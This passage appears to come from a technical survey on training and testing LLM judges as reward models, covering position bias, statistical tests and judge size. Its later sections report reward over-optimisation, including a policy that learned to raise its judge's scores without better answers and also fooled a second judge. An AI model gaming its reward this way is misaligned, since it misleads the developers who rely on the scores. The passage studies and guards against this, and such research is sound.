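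Better explanations can be useful in themselves. Wang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro revise the same selected answers using only a judge's criticisms. It solved 87.2% of the HumanEval+ programming problems with criticisms from their judge and 82.3% with those from a verdict-only judge. On maths problems, the figures were 68.4% and 67.0%. A developer who only needs verdicts has less to gain from the extra scoring.

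### Verdicts that survive a swap

A developer can detect one shortcut, position bias, without reading any rationale, by showing the judge each comparison in both orders. A both-orders filter keeps a comparison only if the judge's verdict is right in both. If the developer trains on both judgments, the filter also balances the data, because each comparison it keeps adds one verdict for the first position and one for the second.

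The judge described earlier is right 90% of the time when the better answer comes first and 60% when it comes second. If the two results are independent, it is right in both orders on 54% of comparisons, and the filter keeps only those. It discards every comparison where the order changed the verdict, and these are the most informative about position bias. DPO can use them, because a verdict that flips is wrong in one of the two orders, and a few more samples in that order will often produce a correct judgment to pair with the wrong one. RISE-Judge similarly used the comparisons that failed GPT-4o's order check in its DPO stage.

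In reinforcement learning, a developer can put both orders in the same batch, as J1 did. By the earlier formula, GRPO pushes towards the right verdict with strength $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. For this judge, that is 0.30 towards the first position in one copy and 0.49 towards the second in the other, a net push of 0.19 towards the second position, against the bias. For a judge with no position bias, the two pushes would cancel. If the copies were in different batches, the average effect would be about the same, but one update would strengthen the bias and another would have to undo it.

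*FairJudge* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses a dedicated DPO stage that aims to make the judge less sensitive to order, length and format. It trains Qwen3-VL models on 16,000 examples that vary these features while keeping the meaning the same. SFT first teaches the judge to follow written criteria. In the DPO stage, a stronger teacher writes the chosen judgment, and the current judge or a weaker one writes the rejected judgment of the same input. GRPO then rewards comparisons that agree with the reference ratings of the two answers.

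Removing the DPO stage modestly lowered the 8B judge's agreement with human labels, from 76.8% to 75.7%, and its agreement with the reference labels on two other test sets, by 1.2 and 3.4 points. The paper's tables don't include how often a verdict changes when the answers swap places, so they don't show how the stage affects position bias. The judge's ratings agreed with its comparisons 65.5% of the time, up from 60.6% for the starting model.

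The way Yang and colleagues build the pairs may also be flawed. A teacher writes every chosen judgment, and a weaker model writes every rejected one. In the SFR-Judge experiment described earlier, pairs of that kind left the judge more sensitive to order than pairs written by one model. Taking both judgments from the same model and checking that the rejected verdict is wrong would be safer.

DeCert's judges became less sensitive to the order of responses, although no part of their training targeted this. On HelpSteer3, the Llama judge gave the same verdict after the two responses were swapped in 74.2% of comparisons, up from 61.2% before training, and the Qwen judge did so in 81.4%, up from 67.9%. Sun and colleagues credit the supervision of rationales, but these figures compare the fully trained judges with untrained ones. FARE and SFR-Judge improved by 5 to 17 points on similar measures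 without training that scored reasons, so ordinary training on correct verdicts may account for much of the change.

A developer can test format the same way as order, by restyling one answer without changing its content and checking that the verdict stays the same. RightDiff's exception applies here too. If the user asked for a table or a 50-word limit, a change of format or length can rightly change the verdict, so the check should exclude such requests.

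## Testing a judge before using it as a reward

When a judge supplies the reward, its mistakes also shape what the model in training (the policy) learns, so a judge can do well on a benchmark and still be a poor reward. Testing should start with quick checks that can rule a judge out and end with a trial run.

### Six tests in order

1. **Held-out comparisons from the training source.** These show whether training worked at all. The developer should hold out whole questions, not just answers. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* tested judges on new answers to questions from their training set and to questions left out of it. Nearly all did worse on the unfamiliar questions, although the same models had written the answers.
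2. **Comparisons from unseen domains and model families.** The developer keeps at least one subject and one family of answer-writing models out of the training data, then compares the judge with its starting model on each. An average over both can hide a fall in one.
3. **Both answer orders.** The developer reports consistent accuracy, along with the position that the inconsistent verdicts favour.
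4. **Pairs matched for length and style.** If the two answers look alike, the judge has to rely on content. A judge that scores 82% on ordinary pairs and 68% on equally hard matched pairs was getting much of its accuracy from appearance. It also helps to include pairs in which the worse answer is longer or more polished.
5. **Agreement with people on a fresh sample.** The prompts should come from the intended use, and the answers from the model the judge will assess.
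6. **A small trial in the intended use.** For choosing among answers, this can be a reranking test like FARE's. For a reward, it is a short training run, with people or a separate judge scoring the results.

A developer can collect human labels the way Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) did for *VerifyBench*, which tests whether judges can check an answer against a known solution. At least two people labelled each item independently, and another settled any disagreement. Yan and colleagues also built a hard set from answers on which five models had split three to two. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which was not one of the five, scored 95.9% on the ordinary set and 87.9% on the hard one. A developer needs a random sample to estimate accuracy, but a second sample of cases on which models disagree will reveal more of the judge's faults.

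### What a few hundred comparisons can show

If a judge is right on a share $p$ of $n$ comparisons, the 95% interval for its true accuracy is roughly

$$p\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At 80% accuracy on 400 comparisons, the margin of error is 3.9 points, so the judge's true accuracy could plausibly be from 76% to 84%. Halving the margin takes four times as many comparisons. Showing each pair of answers in both orders doesn't double the sample size $n$, because both verdicts concern the same two answers.

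Two judges should be tested on the same comparisons, because then only those on which they differ affect the result. Suppose that, out of 400 comparisons, judge A alone is right on 36 and judge B alone on 24. A leads by three points, but the margin of error on that lead is 3.8 points, so B may be just as good. If A alone had been right on 16 and B alone on 4, the lead would still be three points, but the margin of error would be only 2.2.

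Picking the checkpoint with the highest test score also inflates the accuracy estimate. If ten checkpoints all had a true accuracy of 80% and their test errors were independent, the best would score about 83% on 400 comparisons. Real checkpoints make many of the same mistakes, so the inflation is smaller, but the final accuracy should still be measured on comparisons that weren't used to pick the checkpoint.

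### Judges that did well on their own tests

*An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2024) tested four early fine-tuned judges on one another's test sets. JudgeLM and PandaLM were trained to compare answers, Prometheus to rate single answers, and Auto-J to do both. The table gives accuracy in per cent, except on Prometheus's test set, where it gives correlation with reference ratings. The last column covers four sets of comparisons in which the wrong answer looks better.

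| Judge | JudgeLM's test | Prometheus's test | Wrong answer looks better |
|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM | 82.4 | 0.40 | 23–47 |
| PandaLM | 66.4 | 0.42 | 17–43 |
| Auto-J | 77.8 | 0.61 | 21–47 |
| Prometheus | 54.2 | 0.86 | 17–33 |
| GPT-4, prompted | 84.2 | 0.74 | 64–77 |

On their own tests, JudgeLM nearly matched GPT-4 and Prometheus beat GPT-4, but each did badly on the other's test. Prometheus reached 54.2% only by rating the two answers separately, and scored 24.6% when asked to compare them directly. All four judges did worse than chance when the wrong answer looked better.

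Huang and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning had turned each judge into a classifier for one task. As evidence, they trained DeBERTa, a small text classifier, on the same data. It scored 81.3% on JudgeLM's test, only a point below JudgeLM. But it did far worse than Auto-J on Auto-J's test, so their conclusion doesn't fit all four judges equally well.

Two later judges, FARE and SFR-Judge, were trained on several formats and improved across them, which addresses part of this criticism. But their results do not show that a small judge can replace a frontier model, and the training data for both was related to some of the benchmarks used to test them.

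A judge trained on older models' answers can also be worse at judging newer answers than one trained on newer answers. *Shelf Life* trained three models separately on answers from older, weaker models and on answers from newer, stronger ones, using SFT, DPO or both. On olympiad-style maths, the newer training data always produced a better judge of the newer answers. The gain was small with SFT but reached 7.6 points of consistent accuracy with DPO. Each judge trained on only one dataset, so broader training might keep a judge accurate for longer, but a developer can't assume that it will.

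### Why a good benchmark score may not carry over

Judges with similar benchmark scores can produce very different policies when used as rewards. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen3-14B, an ordinary chat model, with RRM-32B, a dedicated judge. Their scores differed by at most 0.6 points on each of three benchmarks. The researchers then trained a Qwen3-8B policy with each judge as the reward. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but on tests of general ability, science, code and instruction following, the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving while the one trained with RRM-32B got much worse.

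Lai and colleagues blame verdicts that are right for poor reasons. On HelpSteer3, 59% of RRM-32B's right verdicts came with reasons that didn't match a reference, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B. This explanation is plausible because a policy can exploit an irrelevant feature that the judge rewards. But two judges are too few to establish it, and Gemini 3 Pro both prepared the references and scored the matches. Gemini's rate was the lowest in the table, at 5.6%, which suggests that the measure partly favours reasoning like Gemini's.

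Accuracy also counts every error equally, while some errors do much more damage in training than others. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows that some wrong rankings are harmless or even helpful to a policy. Accuracy measures that account for this usually predicted training results better, though sometimes still weakly.

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, work out the effect of one wrong verdict when a policy learns by DPO. Let $\Delta$ be the gap between the log-ratios of the better and the worse answer, measured against the reference model. The loss is $\ell_{+}=-\log\sigma(\beta\Delta)$ if the judge picks the better answer and $\ell_{-}=-\log\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$ if it picks the worse one. Because $\sigma(u)+\sigma(-u)=1$,

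$$\nabla\ell_{-}-\nabla\ell_{+}=\beta\,\nabla\Delta$$

Two judges could both be wrong on 20% of comparisons and still affect the policy differently, because the term $\nabla\Delta$ differs from pair to pair. The effects of scattered errors may largely cancel out, but errors that all favour longer answers add up and push the policy towards length.

*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that scalar reward models with higher RewardBench scores did not always lead to better results on Arena-Hard, a chat benchmark scored by an LLM judge. Training with a 7B reward model raised the reward mainly by making answers longer, while a 72B model kept lengths much more stable. Some benchmark designers now check for this mismatch. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) compares its rankings of reward models with the quality of the answers those models select or train a policy to write.

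### Judges of several sizes as rewards

The experiments by Raychev and colleagues trained policies to write short stories. Every model came from the Qwen3 family.

1. The researchers fine-tuned a 32B judge, called Gold, on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories, treating the story with more votes as the better one. Gold writes a verdict with no rationale. It agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs.
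2. Gold labelled about 22,000 more pairs of stories.
3. Those labels trained smaller judges, from 0.6B to 14B parameters. "Answer-only" judges learned by SFT to write just the verdict, and "thinking" judges learned by GRPO to reason first.
4. Policies from 0.6B to 8B trained by online DPO. The policy wrote two new stories for each prompt, and the smaller judge compared them in both orders to supply the preference.
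5. Gold compared stories from different stages of training. The researchers turned its verdicts into Elo ratings, on which a lead of 100 points means winning 64% of comparisons.

The thinking judges agreed with Gold more often at every size. Their accuracy depended heavily on the training method. An untrained 4B thinking judge was right 60.0% of the time. Rejection sampling (STaR) raised this to only 60.7%, while SFT on a larger model's reasoning raised it to 64.7% and GRPO to 83.2%. Mahan and colleagues had also found that rejection sampling barely helped on general requests. The GRPO reward included a bonus for being right in both orders, but GRPO's normalisation cancelled it.

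Used as rewards, however, the answer-only judges usually did better. The table compares the highest Gold rating that each policy reached.

| Policy | Judge | Answer-only lead over thinking | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 0.6B | 41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 4B | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4B | 8B | 41 | −67 to 143 |
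| 4B | 14B | 269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | 302 | 158 to 573 |

Five of the eight intervals exclude zero, but they reflect only uncertainty in the ratings, and a second training run might have ended differently. Even among checkpoints from a single judge's training run, the more accurate one was not always the better reward. A 4B thinking judge's checkpoint with 79.2% accuracy trained a stronger policy than a later checkpoint with 82.3%.

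The researchers summarised the effect of size with a formula, fitted separately for each kind of judge:

$$\text{Elo}\approx b_0+b_P\log_2 P+b_J\log_2 J$$

Here $P$ and $J$ are the sizes of the policy and the judge, and the rating is the average of a run's five highest ratings. With answer-only judges, doubling the policy's size is associated with a gain of 176 points, and doubling the judge's size with a gain of 136. With thinking judges, the gains are 119 and 116 points, respectively.

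The formula explains 95% of the variation, but it has three coefficients for only eight settings per kind of judge, so a close fit is not surprising. The effect of a single increase in judge size can differ a lot from the formula's prediction. For a 4B policy, moving from a 4B to an 8B answer-only judge added 46 points, while the formula predicts 136. Moving from 8B to 14B added 117, close to the predicted 110, but the same step with thinking judges lost 51 points. The results still support using a judge larger than the policy, at least with answer-only judges.

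Over-optimisation means that the judge's scores keep rising while quality, measured separately, falls. In a run with a 4B policy and a 4B thinking judge, the policy's rating from that judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972 between steps 320 and 460, while its Gold rating, which is on a different scale, fell from 803 to 501. By the end, its Gold rating was lower than the 542 of a policy trained with an untrained thinking judge.

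With the 4B thinking judge, larger policies declined sooner. The 8B policy peaked at about step 130 and the 4B policy at about step 320, while the two smallest peaked near the end. Across the eight settings, policies lost an average of 130 points from their peak with thinking judges and 60 with answer-only judges.

Holding the policy closer to its reference model did not help. With an answer-only judge, the peak Gold rating rose from under 400 at $\beta=0.1$ to more than 1,100 at $\beta=0.002$. These runs were fairly short, so a low $\beta$ might still do harm in longer ones.

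### Judges with and without reasoning

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* studied a similar question for general requests, with gpt-oss-120b as the standard. That model scored answers from 0 to 9, producing about 164,000 examples for training Qwen3 judges with 1.7B to 14B parameters. Non-reasoning judges learned through SFT to output only the score. Reasoning judges went through SFT on gpt-oss-120b's reasoning, then GRPO.

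Each judge then supplied the reward for training three policies, based on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, for up to 1,200 steps of GRPO. At intervals, gpt-oss-120b scored the policies on 1,000 held-out prompts. The table shows some of the judges' agreement with gpt-oss-120b beforehand, corrected for chance so that 100 is perfect, and the scores gpt-oss-120b gave the policies trained with those judges.

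| Judge | Agreement with gpt-oss-120b | Its scores for the policies by the end |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Low |
| 14B, no reasoning, with criteria from gpt-oss-120b | 89.7 | Low |
| 8B, reasoning, GRPO only | 86.0 | Low |
| 4B, reasoning, SFT then GRPO | 85.9 | High |
| 8B, reasoning, SFT then GRPO | 89.3 | High |

Agreement did not predict the outcome. The judge with the highest agreement in the table led to over-optimisation, while by this standard a 4B judge with agreement almost four points lower did not. Larger non-reasoning judges delayed the decline, but neither they nor a KL penalty prevented it. Among reasoning judges, those that had learned from longer reasoning produced policies that scored better.

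However, when the researchers read the outputs of one such policy, they found that it had learned to raise its scores without giving better answers. Rewriting the judge's instructions didn't solve this. The policy also scored near the top of Arena-Hard's creative-writing section, where GPT-4.1 was the judge, so a second judge didn't reveal the problem either. Both judges come from OpenAI, but there is no evidence that a judge from another company would have done better.

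The two studies seem to disagree about whether a judge should reason. One explanation is that the thinking judges in the story experiments could not learn from Gold's reasoning, because Gold gives only verdicts. Reasoning judges trained by GRPO alone also did badly in the March study. Another explanation is that each standard favoured policies trained by judges like itself. Gold preferred policies trained by answer-only judges, and gpt-oss-120b, which reasons, preferred policies trained by judges that had copied its reasoning. Raychev and colleagues raise a similar possibility about Gold but do not test it. A developer should therefore try both kinds of judge rather than rely on either result.

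### How long a trial has to run

A trial can end before over-optimisation begins. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, measured the share of a policy's gain that a stronger standard doesn't support:

$$\text{unsupported share}=1-\frac{\text{gain under the standard}}{\text{gain under the reward model}}$$

If the reward model's score rises by 1.0 and the standard's by 0.6, both in standard deviations, the unsupported share is 40%. In one run, this share was 7% at step 50 and 39% at step 600, and the standard's score stopped rising at step 370. A trial that ended at step 50 would have made the reward model look excellent. Across four combinations of policy and reward model, the final share ranged from 41% to 66%. These were scalar models of 1 to 2 billion parameters, so the figures may not apply to generative judges, but a short trial would probably be misleading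 for them too.

Having the judge choose the best of several answers takes less compute than other trials because it needs no training. With 64 answers per prompt, the average unsupported share was 42% for reward models trained on 5,000 pairs and 17% for those trained on 80,000. This trial can therefore identify a weak judge, but a good result doesn't show that a judge will work as a reward. In one training run, a preference for certain formatting accounted for 35% of the unsupported gain, but it accounted for none when the same reward model only chose among answers.

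The trial of a judge intended as a reward should last as long as the planned training run, or the run should stop where the trial did. Spot checks during the run also help. Wang and colleagues randomly replaced some rewards with the stronger standard's score, minus a penalty for unsupported gains. They made the penalty smaller when checks were more frequent, so the expected penalty stayed the same. Checking 20% of answers gave a win rate of 71.4% over the starting policy, compared with 67.2% for checking 2% and 66.6% for no checks. Using the lower of two reward models' scores gave a lower win rate of 61.4%.

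### When to retrain, and the limit of testing by model

A judge probably needs retraining when any of these happens:

- Its scores for the policy keep rising while ratings from people level off or fall.
- Its agreement with people falls by more than sampling error. A drop from 80% to 72% is within the margin with 200 comparisons in each sample (8.3 points), but not with 400 (5.9 points).
- It becomes less consistent across answer orders, or less accurate on matched pairs, when it judges the policy's latest answers.
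- The policy's answers grow longer or more alike, and people do not prefer them.
- It has to assess a new generation of models or a new kind of question.

An older judge doesn't have to be retrained from scratch. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, continuing DPO on newer answers made two of three older judges almost as good as judges trained only on the newer answers. Two of the three also judged older answers better than the judges trained only on newer ones.

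Most of these tests are cheaper if a larger model replaces people, but two models can make the same mistakes. Preference leakage is one cause. Wang and colleagues also found that reward models scored answers from their own model family 0.10 to 0.17 standard deviations too high, even though all the reward models had learned from the same comparisons. In the story experiments, a larger Qwen model compared the best stories from answer-only and thinking runs in two settings. It chose the answer-only story in 42 of 80 cases (52.5%, with an interval from 42% to 63%), which neither confirms nor rules out the lead found with Gold.

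High agreement between a judge and a larger model can be a sign that they share errors. Suppose each is wrong on 20% of comparisons. If their errors are independent, they agree on 68% of comparisons, and the larger model is right on 80% of those the judge gets wrong. If half of each model's errors are shared, they agree on 80% of comparisons, but the larger model is right on only half of those the judge gets wrong. The second judge would look better from agreement alone, although both are equally accurate, so human labels are needed to tell the two cases apart.
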